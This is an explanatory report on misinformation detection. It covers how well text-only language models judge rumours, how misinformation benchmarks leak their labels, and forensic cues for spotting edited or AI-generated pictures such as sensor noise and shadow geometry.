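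Instead of giving a verdict on the flood posts, a text-only system could return "60% likely to be false" or "this depends on the picture", and a platform could then pass the posts to a person. Language models can often decline to answer if developers give them that option. In tests for their *CaptionQA* benchmark, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked questions about pictures without supplying the pictures or any description of them. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose "Cannot answer" about 93% of the time.

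### Rumours that words can settle

Many misleading posts include a picture that adds nothing to the claim, such as a politician's official headshot in an example from *MMMMM* (2026), a classification of the ways posts with pictures mislead. Not having such a picture does not make a text-only system less accurate.

Some rumours have no picture. After a knife attack in Southport, England, in July 2024, false rumours that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant began to spread within two hours, and violent riots followed. The claim was entirely verbal, and official information could contradict it. Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) use the case in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* to explain why speed matters. In their system, a small trained program reads posts about a claim as they arrive and decides when there is enough evidence, and a language model then judges the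 claim once. On four collections of real rumours, the system detected rumours earlier and more accurately than previous methods.

A text-only system can still learn about a picture from what people write after seeing it. If someone replies "this is from 2019", the system can use that reply. But it has to wait for a person to notice and post the information, which may take hours.

How well language models judge a claim made in words depends mostly on the evidence they have. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the American site PolitiFact, which rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of claims given that label that deserved it with the share of claims deserving the label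 that received it. Macro F1 averages these scores, weighting each label equally, and a perfect score is 1.

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when given only the claim and the speaker's name. Versions designed to reason at length gained an average of only 0.06 where they improved, and one scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but made Google's Gemini models slightly worse, probably because those models seldom retrieved anything useful. The best result, 0.90, came when DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

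Each of those summaries ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so 0.90 mainly measures whether a model can pick out the right summary and copy its label. Search gave models a similar advantage, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the six-point scale is harsh because an answer of "False" for "Mostly false" gets no credit. DeVerna and colleagues add that most of the claims were old and that models may do worse on new ones, which matters here because rumours are new by definition.

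A second set of results uses AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each labelled supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy with no evidence and 72.4% as part of InFact, a system that searches a store of web articles. The winning system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest scored only 0.33, according to its developers' paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). That score understates how often its verdicts were right, because the contest counted a verdict only if the evidence behind it was good enough. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes this rule and adds that entrants had to use open models and finish each claim in under a minute.

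A fact-checking system can fail even when it has the evidence it needs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims with a fairly small open model. When they gave it a tiny store guaranteed to contain the evidence, it got 65.0% of the AVeriTeC claims right. When it had to search the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points across the three sets of claims. Even with the tiny store, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, though it had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model declined to decide, and in the other 18 an automatic check overturned the model's definite verdict.

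Newer models do better on some tasks. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash mostly scored between about 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1 on Reddit posts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots answered 88.1% of factual questions about emerging news correctly, and the four best got more than 90% right. Those questions had known answers, which a new rumour often lacks.

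Human disagreement also limits these scores. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) cites a study of 188 posts on X in which the chatbot Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A score near 60% on such posts may therefore be about as good as the labels allow.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) observes that fact-checking benchmarks have focused almost exclusively on textual claims, although online misinformation increasingly involves pictures and video. Some of these textual claims began as visual ones and are easier to check because a fact-checker has already put the visual content into words. For example, a language model can check the PolitiFact entry "Video shows Elon Musk saying Oreos are 'satanic'" because the sentence describes the video. Someone sharing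 the video could write only "Unbelievable", which would leave a text-only detector with nothing to check.

### Finding a published fact-check, and judging by style

Many rumours come back after a fact-checker has dealt with them, so a system can search for an existing fact-check with similar wording. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to do this in several languages. For each social media post, a system had to list ten claims from a large database of fact-checks, and it succeeded if at least one was relevant. *Duluth at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reports that its entry, which used simple word matching, succeeded for 69% of the test posts but came only 23rd of 28.

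In the data behind the contest, roughly 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks depended on something visible in a picture or video, so no system could find them from text. If that share comes from the 100 links that the team inspected by hand, the true figure could be between about 9% and 23%. The 15% share is low compared with the 80% of false claims that depend on media, probably because a post can rely on a picture for proof and still state the claim in words. The organisers also gave entrants any text that software could read inside the pictures.

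A system can find a matching fact-check and still not know whether a post is true. Suppose a fact-checker has exposed one of the false Aldmere photographs. All 100 posts have the same caption, so all 100 match that fact-check, including the 40 true ones. To tell the true posts from the false ones, the system would have to compare the picture in each post with the picture in the fact-check.

The same problem affects systems that compare two captions. *MultiCaption* (2026) found that text alone is enough to recognise when two captions contradict each other, but deciding which one is false requires the picture's true context. A system must also establish that both captions belong to the same picture, which is a visual task.

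Older rumour detectors relied heavily on how a post was written. *A Cross-Modal Rumor Detection Scheme via Contrastive Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces these detectors from simple word counts to neural networks such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Style helps when people who post falsehoods write differently from others, for example with more capital letters or a more alarmed tone. In the formula, this difference moves P(false | t) away from one half.

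A false caption can easily copy the style of a true one. WarMonitor3's post about the elderly couple in Paris described the picture much as a news agency might. General language models are also not automatically good at recognising rumours from text. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) found that they did poorly on PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about breaking news, unless researchers designed the prompts carefully.

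### Reading the words inside the picture

A simple improvement is to run text-recognition software on the picture and add any text it finds to the words of the post. This is often worthwhile, because about 80% of the images in the AMMEBA survey contained text. Raters judged that this text usually mattered to the false claim, although some of it was incidental, such as shop signs.

In one example from the SemEval data, the main text of a Spanish post complained that the left always relied on lies and tied up every loose end, an opinion with little to check. The attached image was a screenshot of another post, whose writer claimed that a polling station had put the ballots of the Vox party next to those of Volt to confuse old people. Fact-checkers rated the post partly false. A text-only detector given only the main text would have had almost nothing to examine.

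If the picture is only a background for a written claim, text recognition recovers everything that matters. The writing can also be a false caption on a genuine photograph, which Dufour and colleagues found to be the more common arrangement for miscaptioned images. The software then recovers only the caption, and a detector given "Aldmere last night" can still score at most 60%.

Edited writing in a picture is harder still to catch. In one of AMMEBA's examples, someone replaced the words "Singapore Airlines" in a photograph of an aeroplane with other words. Text-recognition software returns the new words just as it would return genuine ones. A forged screenshot poses the same problem, since its words may be legible and the only sign of forgery may be in the pixels or the layout.

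Text was rarest in images that looked like ordinary photographs and in AI-generated images. Text recognition therefore helps least with AI-generated images, the type that has grown fastest. The AMMEBA figures end in 2023, and image generators have improved since, so AI-generated images may now include text more often.

### Describing the picture in words

Developers can go further and have a vision-language model write a description of the picture, which a text-only language model then reads along with the post. This is convenient, since the language model can stay as it is. But a description comes entirely from the picture, so it can't contain more information about the post than the picture does. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this for any representation of an input. The best possible scores therefore come in a fixed order:

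A(text) ≤ A(text + description) ≤ A(text + picture)

In the flood example, the score still rises from 60% to 70% if the descriptions mention the palm trees, but it stays at 60% if every description reads "a flooded street".

Giving a language model a text description of an image works well when the falsehood is obvious from the content. Dufour and colleagues show an image of a flooded subway with a digitally added shark, and a model could reasonably flag "a shark swimming in a subway station" as doubtful without seeing the image. Another of their examples shows the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore with a claim that it was a hotel in Kenya. The contradiction is plain if the description names the resort, but is lost if it mentions only "a large modern hotel".

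*CaptionQA* measures how much information is lost in general when a description replaces an image. Yang and colleagues used AI models to write multiple-choice questions about 657 images, then removed duplicates, faulty questions and those a language model could answer without the image, which left 33,027. They compared vision-language models' scores when answering from the images with a text-only model's scores when answering from those models' descriptions. The text-only model scored 9 to 16 points lower with descriptions from the strongest commercial models, and 11 to 32 points lower with descriptions from open models.

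These questions concern things that anyone can see in the image, such as objects, colours and layout. Whether a rumour is true often depends on other things, as with the picture of the elderly couple in Paris. A model might accurately describe it as "an elderly man and woman in their underwear on a city street, with other people behind them", but the same description would fit a photograph of a real couple whom robbers had stripped. Given only this description, the language model could not tell the two pictures apart.

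The description leaves out the evidence that exposed the picture. The SynthID watermark is a pattern in the pixels, so it is lost when the picture is put into words. A description could mention the distorted hand and the merged heads, but a short summary of the scene probably wouldn't. The description also loses the details that identify this particular picture, so the same sentence would fit both versions in circulation.

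Removing the picture also makes its source harder to trace. Once journalists had written about the case, a web search for an elderly couple in their underwear might lead to their articles. Before that, the surest way to find the original post, with its AI label, was to search with the image itself, which the language model no longer has.

A developer can recover some of this by having the language model generate specific questions for the vision-language model, such as whether the hands look normal or what kind of bollard stands in the foreground. The answers could be much more useful than a general description. The vision-language model is then examining the picture, so the system as a whole is no longer text-only. It still needs a watermark detector to read SynthID and an image search to find the labelled original.

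## Why do text-only models still score well on some rumour benchmarks?

Many test sets for rumour detectors pair pictures with captions, but on several widely used sets, a model that receives both does not beat one that receives only the captions. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained several versions of the same small model on the output of CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare. One version received only captions, one received only pictures, and two received both. One of those two joined the lists, and the other used attention, which lets a model weigh its inputs against each other.

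| Test set | Captions only | Pictures only | Both, joined | Both, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 66.9% | 61.8% |
| Twitter | 74.7% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Fakeddit | 90.9% | 90.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

The captions-only version scored highest on COSMOS, by at least five points, and the pictures-only version scored highest on Twitter. Combining text and images helped on Fakeddit, but the versions that used only one of them each scored above 90%.

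A benchmark has modality bias when a model can succeed on it from the words alone or the picture alone. An extra input can't lower the best possible score, but a trained model can still do worse with it. For their tests on COSMOS, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on automatically generated pairs of news photographs and false captions. On similar held-out pairs, the versions with both inputs scored about 94% and the captions-only version 87%. On the real rumours in COSMOS, the captions-only version scored higher, so what the models had learned about matching pictures to captions did not carry over well.

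The captions-only version's lead on COSMOS also depends on the training data. Averaged over nine training sets, the versions that used both images and captions scored only 2% to 3% lower.

### How collection gives away the label

Sometimes a model doesn't need the picture to detect a false post. One COSMOS item claims that dead people turned up to vote, with a picture only loosely related to the claim. Papadopoulos and colleagues call such cases "asymmetric", because one half of the post contains the falsehood and the other adds little. They sorted 200 random COSMOS samples by the categories that Snopes uses. About 41% were false claims with a decorative picture, and another 7% had a caption that repeated what a misleading picture showed. Only 52% were miscaptioned pictures, which require a model to compare the picture with the caption.

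The other cause is the way researchers gather true and false items. COSMOS took its 850 true pairs from news organisations and its 850 false ones from Snopes. News captions and viral claims differ in wording, so a model can score well by recognising the kind of text without checking the claim.

The original COSMOS test also leaked the answer more directly, because it supplied two captions with every picture. *Synthetic Misinformers* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, found that the second caption of a false item either described the picture correctly or explained why the first was wrong. One stated that a "trampoline bridge" in Paris was a concept design for a competition. The developers of COSMOS had reported 88% accuracy with both captions. With only the first caption, the best combined model in *Synthetic Misinformers* reached 58.1%, and a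 captions-only model reached 59.1%. These models differed from the one that scored 88%, so the leak may not account for the whole drop.

In *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) built the Fakeddit benchmark from over a million posts in 22 subreddits, the themed forums of the site Reddit, and gave every post in a forum the same label. Posts from a US news forum count as true, and those from a forum for headlines by the satirical paper The Onion count as satire. All the "manipulated" pictures come from replies in a forum where people edit photographs for fun. A model that can tell which forum a post came from can therefore predict its label.

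Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting punctuation, numbers and words such as "colorized" that reveal the forum. They also had two researchers sort 150 posts into six types to check the labels. The researchers' agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues reviewed 300 Fakeddit samples and judged that only about 14% were misinformation in which picture and caption mislead together. About 40% were memes, visual jokes and similar material that few people would call misinformation.

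The Weibo dataset, from the Chinese social network, has a similar problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* that its 4,779 true posts came from Xinhua, China's state news agency, and its 4,749 false ones from Weibo's own service for exposing misinformation. A model could score well by learning how a news agency writes.

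In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular set of news articles without pictures, whose true articles all come from the news agency Reuters and whose false ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A model given only each article's subject label, and none of its text, got a perfect F1 score because the true and false articles had no subject labels in common.

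Verma cleaned the data by removing the subject labels, the agency's name (which appeared in 99.2% of the true articles) and thousands of duplicates, but F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 words that mattered most to the model still left F1 at 0.93. Editorial style runs through the whole text, so deleting revealing words, as Nakamura and colleagues did, probably leaves much of the signal in place. When Verma tested the trained models on LIAR, a set of short claims that PolitiFact had rated, none did better than always guessing the more common label.

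A post's topic can also reveal its label. In the Twitter datasets PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16, posts about the same event often share a label. If researchers split the posts at random, posts about one event end up in both the training and the test data. According to *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022), a model can learn to associate the words "paul walker", the name of an American actor, with the label "True".

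The Twitter set with pictures, built for a 2016 contest on verifying images, is biased towards the picture over the text. Many of its pictures are edited, so the falsehood is in the picture whatever the tweet's text. The set also has far more tweets than pictures, with 16,440 tweets and 410 pictures for training, and 1,090 tweets and 104 pictures for testing. Because the same pictures recur with different text, a model can learn to ignore the text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their combined text-and-image model one picture with three different captions, it labelled all three "true".

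The small number of test pictures also makes the scores unreliable. Each picture comes with about ten tweets on average, so misjudging one lowers the score by about one percentage point. The pictures-only version's lead of 3.2 points over the better combined version could therefore come from three or four pictures. Earlier teams had also tuned their models on the test posts. After Papadopoulos and colleagues corrected this, the pictures-only version scored 81.0% and the combined ones about 77%.

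### VERITE's remedy

Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE to remove these shortcuts. They started with Snopes and Reuters fact-checks of miscaptioned pictures, left out every case in which the picture was only decoration, and took the picture, the false caption and a true caption from each remaining article. One picture shows a railway bridge in Russia that collapsed in June 2020, and its false caption placed the collapse in the 2022 war with Ukraine.

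They then rewrote the captions so that the wording would not reveal which ones were false. They deleted words such as "allegedly", gave the false captions the same grammar as the true ones, and made both begin with a phrase such as "An image shows". They then searched Google for a different picture that seemed to fit each true caption. For the Russian bridge, they found a picture of a collapsed railway bridge in Chile.

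VERITE contains 1,000 picture-caption pairs: 338 true pairs, 338 real pictures with a false caption, and 324 true captions with the wrong picture. VERITE calls only the second type "miscaptioned" and the third "out of context", but this report counts both as miscaptioned. Each original picture appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, and nearly every true caption appears once with its own picture and once with a wrong one. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this "modality balancing".

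The shortcuts mostly disappeared. On the three-way test, where guessing gives about 33%, captions-only versions scored 33% to 44% and pictures-only versions scored 33% to 38%. The best combined version reached 52.1%. That is low, and the model recognised only a third of the pictures with false captions, but using both inputs finally gave an advantage.

The balancing is incomplete, however, because the false captions appear only once. A captions-only model that recognised every false caption would get all 338 of those pairs right, and it could get 338 more right by labelling every true caption "true". It would score 67.6%, about twice the score of guessing. Rewriting the captions is meant to prevent this, but it may not fully succeed.

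Two simpler tests show a strength and a weakness of this design. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether models could tell true pairs from true captions with the wrong pictures, no model that used only captions scored above 51%. When the models had to tell true pairs from pictures with false captions, the best captions-only model scored 64.8%, slightly more than any model that used both captions and pictures.

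### Measuring bias post by post

The scores so far describe whole test sets, but within one set some posts need both halves and others do not. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to sort individual posts automatically. Their method labels each post as biased towards the picture, biased towards the text, or balanced, and the label is a majority vote of three measures:

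- "Modality benefit" compares whether a model gets the post right from the picture alone, the text alone and both.
- "Modality flow" uses the attention inside a vision-language model to estimate how much the picture and the words each influenced its answer. It counts a post as balanced if their shares differ by less than 0.25.
- "Modality causal effect" replaces parts of the post with blanks, such as the main object in the picture or the key words, and finds which part changes the answer most.

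The benefit measure borrows the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Lin and colleagues set the winnings V to the number of inputs the model received if its answer was right, and to zero if it was wrong. The picture's share is then:

φ(picture) = ½ × [V(picture) + V(both) − V(text)]

The text's share is calculated the same way with the two inputs swapped, so the picture's share minus the text's share is V(picture) − V(text). A post therefore counts as biased towards the picture exactly when the pictures-only model is right and the text-only model is wrong. If both are right, the post counts as balanced, even though a model could answer correctly without comparing the picture with the words.

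To test the method, three people judged 300 posts from Fakeddit and 300 from MMFakeBench, a set with many AI-made fakes. The automatic vote agreed with them on 79.3% of the Fakeddit posts and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench posts, only modestly better than the 75% and 74% that would result from calling every post balanced. Replacing one of the underlying detectors with another lowered agreement to as little as 68% on Fakeddit and 60% on MMFakeBench. The method may help researchers find suspicious posts, but it is not reliable enough to certify a test set as fair.

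People judged only 10% of the Fakeddit posts to be biased towards the text, yet a captions-only model labelled 90.9% of the set correctly. This may be partly because, in some posts, the words and the picture are each enough to identify the correct label. The rest of the gap probably comes from the style of the forums, which a person judging one post at a time would not treat as evidence.

### Removing the words or the picture

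Another way to find out whether the words or the picture matter more is to remove one and see how much accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues did this with five detection systems on Weibo, Twitter and GossipCop, a set of celebrity stories. They replaced the picture with a plain white image, replaced the words with blank tokens, or swapped in the picture or words of another post.

Losing the text lowered scores far more than losing the image on all three datasets, and blanking or swapping the image usually made no significant difference. A standard combination of an image model and BERT scored 87.2% on GossipCop, 90.4% on Weibo and 66.0% on Twitter when both inputs were intact. The GossipCop score is less impressive than it looks, because about 80% of the stories are true and a model could score 80% by calling every story true.

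Text-only models can score well, according to Wang and colleagues, because the text of a post usually tells the whole story, while the picture shows one scene from it. This explanation fits GossipCop, where the texts average about 566 words and most of the pictures are photographs of celebrities, which look much the same beside true and false gossip.

On Twitter, Wang and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose pictures-only model beat everything else. The two teams may have divided the posts differently, but their models also differed. Wang and colleagues' full system scored 66%, well below the 81% or more that Papadopoulos and colleagues got from pictures alone, so it probably made poor use of the pictures. Removing an input shows how much a particular model relied on it, and a model may use much less information than the input contains.

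In a much larger study, *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) later found the opposite pattern. They combined five image models and five text models in several ways and ran 3,375 experiments on three newer test sets. They trained each system on both images and text, then removed one at test time. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

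| Test set | Loss without the text | Loss without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 8.52 | 26.62 |
| MMFakeBench | 5.33 | 10.01 |
| VLDBench | 3.49 | 14.17 |

On MiRAGeNews, the full systems averaged about 88% accuracy, compared with about 80% without the text and 62% without the picture. Across all the experiments, removing the picture reduced accuracy more than removing the text in 82% of comparisons.

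The difference comes mainly from how the fakes were made. The two studies share no test set. In *MiRAGeNews* (2024), image generators made the pictures in the false items and GPT-4 wrote their captions, while the real items come mostly from the *New York Times*. A model can therefore solve much of the task by distinguishing AI-generated pictures from press photographs, without checking whether the captions are true. In GossipCop, the pictures are mostly ordinary photographs whether the story is true or false, so the model has to rely on the text.

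Sharma and Patil's experimental setup also favoured pictures. They cut every text to 64 tokens (about 50 words), although VLDBench consists of whole articles. They also kept the image and text models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the text model itself, using up to 128 tokens of each text.

Removing an input only at test time can also exaggerate its importance, because the system was trained on complete posts. Without pictures, several systems tested on VLDBench scored between 46% and 50% on a two-way choice. Always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%, so the missing pictures had disrupted these systems' predictions. A model trained on the text alone would probably do better.

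### What a benchmark score shows, and what a fair test needs

A high score shows that a model can sort items collected in the same way as the test set, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model will handle new rumours. Sharma and Patil's systems averaged about 88% on MiRAGeNews after training on it, but scored 55% on MMFakeBench and 45% on VLDBench. Papadopoulos and colleagues' combined models fell from about 95% on Fakeddit to between 52% and 58% on COSMOS.

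A model that learned from MiRAGeNews to look for signs of AI generation would have no basis for flagging a genuine picture with a false caption, the most common type of fake on X. Similarly, a text-only model that scores well on Weibo may have learned to recognise a news agency's style, which a false caption can copy.

A fair test has to make a post's text and image each useless on its own for judging whether the post is true. The simplest design uses two pictures and two captions. Suppose one picture shows last night's flood in the imaginary town of Aldmere and the other shows a 2019 flood in Brackwell, another imaginary town.

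| | Caption: "Aldmere last night" | Caption: "Brackwell, 2019" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the Aldmere flood | True | False |
| Photograph of the Brackwell flood | False | True |

In a balanced benchmark, each caption and each photograph appears in one true pair and one false pair. A model that uses only the caption or only the photograph will score exactly 50%, whatever it has learned about style, topics or sources. VERITE comes close to this design, but its false captions never appear with a picture that would make them true. NewsCLIPpings reuses its captions in this way, but software chose its mismatched pairs, which may not resemble the ones people share.

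The same principle applies to AI-generated pictures. A fair test would include some with accurate captions, such as "AI illustration of the rumoured Aldmere flood", and some real photographs with false captions, so that detecting AI generation would not be enough to identify false rumours. It would also need rumours about recent events, because a model may have seen fact-checks of older ones in its training data.

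Such a test measures whether a model compares the picture with the words, and it deliberately leaves out rumours that can be identified from the words alone. Its score would therefore not predict how many rumours the model would catch on a real platform, where both kinds circulate. To estimate that, researchers also need a sample of actual posts, and they should report the captions-only and pictures-only scores beside the combined one. Those two extra scores are easy to produce, and they were enough to reveal the problem on COSMOS and Twitter.

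## What gives away an edited or AI-generated picture?

An unaltered photograph records light that reached one sensor from one scene at one moment, which the camera then processed and saved. An edit adds material that the sensor did not record in that place, and a generative model can only imitate what a real scene and sensor produce. Forensic analysts look for flaws in the edit or the imitation. Their methods don't help with a genuine picture that has a false caption, because the picture itself has no such flaws.

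Ordinary sharing destroys part of the evidence. Platforms usually shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, which discards fine detail. A screenshot loses even more, because the phone saves a new image of its display without the original file's record of the camera and the time. A cue that works on an original file may therefore be useless on the copy that readers see.

### Copied and pasted regions

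One of the oldest digital edits copies part of a picture elsewhere in the same picture, for example to cover a person with pavement or make a crowd look larger. Forgers often rotate, resize or flip the copy so that it blends in, which makes it harder to find, according to *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025).

To find an area copied from one part of a picture to another, software picks out distinctive points such as corners, describes the surroundings of each point as a list of numbers, and looks for points with nearly identical lists. A single matching pair is weak evidence, but forty pairs that are all 300 pixels apart in the same direction suggest a copied block. Repeated features, such as rows of identical windows, can cause false alarms. Moderate recompression changes both copies slightly but leaves them alike, so this cue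 survives sharing better than most pixel evidence.

Pasting in material from another picture, known as splicing, may leave a visible boundary. The edge of the pasted object can be sharper than other edges at the same distance, or it can carry a fringe of colour from its old background. Blurring the edge hides the join but leaves a strip smoother than its surroundings. Recompressing or shrinking the picture blurs every edge, so the pasted one stands out less.

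The pasted material may also have a different compression history from the rest of the picture. A JPEG file stores a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The software calculates how much of each of 64 patterns, from flat to finely striped, a block contains, and rounds each amount to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the camera used a step of 6 for one pattern, so the photograph's amounts are 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on. The forger pastes in an object that never went through this rounding, then saves the result with a step of 2. Apart from small rounding errors, the photograph's amounts are still multiples of 6, but the object's amounts also include 2, 4, 8 and 10.

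If a platform then saves the whole picture with a step of 10, every amount becomes 0, 10, 20 or 30. The photograph's own blocks keep only a slight unevenness, because 6 and 12 both round to 10, while only 30 rounds to 30.

*Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) shows that differences in JPEG compression history don't reveal every edit. On CoMoFoD, a set of pictures with regions copied within the same picture, its method had an AUC of 0.499. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine picture, so 0.5 is chance. The copied regions had the same compression history as their surroundings, so there was no difference to find.

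The same method scored 0.992 on the copied regions in another test set, CASIA, apparently because the editing had left compression traces. That score reflects how CASIA's creators made their fakes, much as the scores on Weibo and Fakeddit partly reflect how researchers collected the posts.

Newer systems use a neural network trained to mark the edited pixels, without anyone deciding in advance which traces it should look for. Researchers often score these systems with F1, which here measures the overlap between the marked pixels and the truly edited ones. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (2026) tested its own network and an earlier one, Mesorch, at several levels of JPEG compression, including none. On the AutoSplice test set, its own network averaged 0.43 and Mesorch 0.34. On SAGI-D-9K, they averaged 0.71 and 0.70, so the scores depended much more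 on the test set than on the network. In the tests for *SDiFL* (2025), every such method lost accuracy on pictures that had passed through social networks such as Facebook, Weibo and WeChat.

### Sensor noise

Manufacturing flaws make each pixel in a camera's sensor slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and the error stays the same from one photograph to the next. Analysts call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU, and use it as the camera's fingerprint because no two sensors are exactly alike.

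To extract it, an analyst runs the picture I through a denoising filter F and subtracts the result. *A comparison study of CNN denoisers on PRNU extraction* (2021) writes the remainder, or residual, as:

W = I − F(I)

The residual contains the fingerprint, random noise, and some detail from the scene that the filter mistook for noise. To isolate the fingerprint K, the analyst combines the residuals of N photographs from the same camera:

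K = Σᵢ W⁽ⁱ⁾ I⁽ⁱ⁾ ÷ Σᵢ (I⁽ⁱ⁾)²

All operations apply pixel by pixel. Multiplying by I gives more weight to bright photographs, which carry a clearer mark because the error grows with brightness. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive adds 2 to a true value of 200 but only 0.2 to a value of 20. Random noise and scene detail vary between photographs and largely cancel out.

The analyst can then test whether a new picture came from that camera. The expected mark in the picture is I × K, and the test is how closely the residual follows it:

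ρ = Σ (W − W̄)(IK − mean(IK)) ÷ √[Σ (W − W̄)² × Σ (IK − mean(IK))²]

The sums run over all pixels, and W̄ is the average of W. The correlation ρ lies between −1 and 1 and should be close to 0 if the picture came from a different camera. Even for the right camera it is usually small, because most of the residual is not fingerprint. But a picture has millions of pixels, and a small correlation over that many is unlikely to arise by chance.

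To find an edit, the analyst measures how closely the noise in each small area of the picture matches the camera's fingerprint. According to *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013), the fingerprint is present throughout an untouched photograph but absent where someone tampered with it, so an unexpectedly weak match probably means the area was edited. The expected strength depends on the content, since a black coat produces a weak fingerprint even when it is genuine.

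The method needs a set of photographs taken with the camera in question. A news agency could supply them for its own photographer, but someone who posts a picture of a riot anonymously usually will not.

Modern phones also make it harder to match a picture to the phone that took it. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 pictures from 30 recent Google, Samsung and Apple phones. Their score compares the correlation at the correct alignment with the average at all other alignments, and an older study had treated 60 as the threshold for a match. On these phones, no fixed threshold separated the right phone from other phones of the same model with the same software. The scores overlapped most for the iPhone 17 Pro Max.

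Phones of the same model share part of their camera fingerprint, which raises the match score for phones that did not take the picture. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found such a shared pattern in several Galaxy models and showed that it caused false matches.

To fix this, Loison and colleagues subtracted the average score the picture gets with other phones of the same model and software. If a picture scores 200 with the suspected phone and 180 on average with the others, only the difference of 20 counts. This improved the results, particularly for Apple phones, so the individual fingerprint seems to survive the phone's processing. They measured performance at a false positive rate of 5%, which they consider too high for real forensic work. Some phone groups had only 40 comparisons between a picture and the wrong phone, so a single error there changes the rate by 2.5 percentage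 points.

Sharing a picture can ruin the test. ρ compares each pixel with the same pixel on the sensor, but cropping shifts the pixels and resizing merges them, so the analyst first has to find the right shift and scale. Compression also removes much of the faint pattern. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) adds that the filters people apply before posting distort the pattern.

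### Shadows, reflections and perspective

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed many of the methods for checking a picture's physics. Longreads (2026), which summarised a profile of him in *Science*, traces the idea to a forged photograph from the 2004 US presidential campaign that placed the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, next to the actress Jane Fonda.

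Shadows give the clearest test. In the scene, a straight line from the tip of a lamp post's shadow through the top of the post leads to the light source. A lens without distortion keeps straight lines straight, so the three points also lie on one line in the photograph. If the scene has one light source, all such lines must meet at a single point, where the light appears in the image or would appear if the frame were larger.

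Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, pasted a car from an unrelated photograph into a picture of a sunny street. Few people would notice anything wrong. Lines joining the street's own objects to their shadows met at one point, but the lines joining the car to its shadow missed it.

The invented measurements below illustrate the calculation. The photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, and each position gives the distance from the left edge, then from the bottom edge.

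| Object | Point on its shadow | Matching point on the object | Where the line reaches a height of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp post | (200, 100) | (450, 300) | (1200, 900) |
| Street sign | (600, 100) | (750, 300) | (1200, 900) |
| Pedestrian | (400, 50) | (560, 220) | (1200, 900) |
| Car | (700, 100) | (720, 200) | (860, 900) |

The lines from the lamp post and the sign cross at (1200, 900), above and to the right of the frame. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so a third is needed to test whether that point is meaningful. The pedestrian's line passes through the same point, which must therefore be the sun's position. The car's line misses it by about 333 pixels, a third of the picture's width.

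Careless measurement could not easily explain such a gap. The two points on the car's line are 102 pixels apart, and the sun's position is about nine times as far from the shadow, so a 3-pixel error in the point on the car would move the line by about 28 pixels at the sun. The analyst would have to misplace that point by about 36 pixels for the line to pass through the sun.

Measured lines never meet exactly, even in a genuine photograph. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, therefore calculates the point v with the smallest total squared distance to all the lines:

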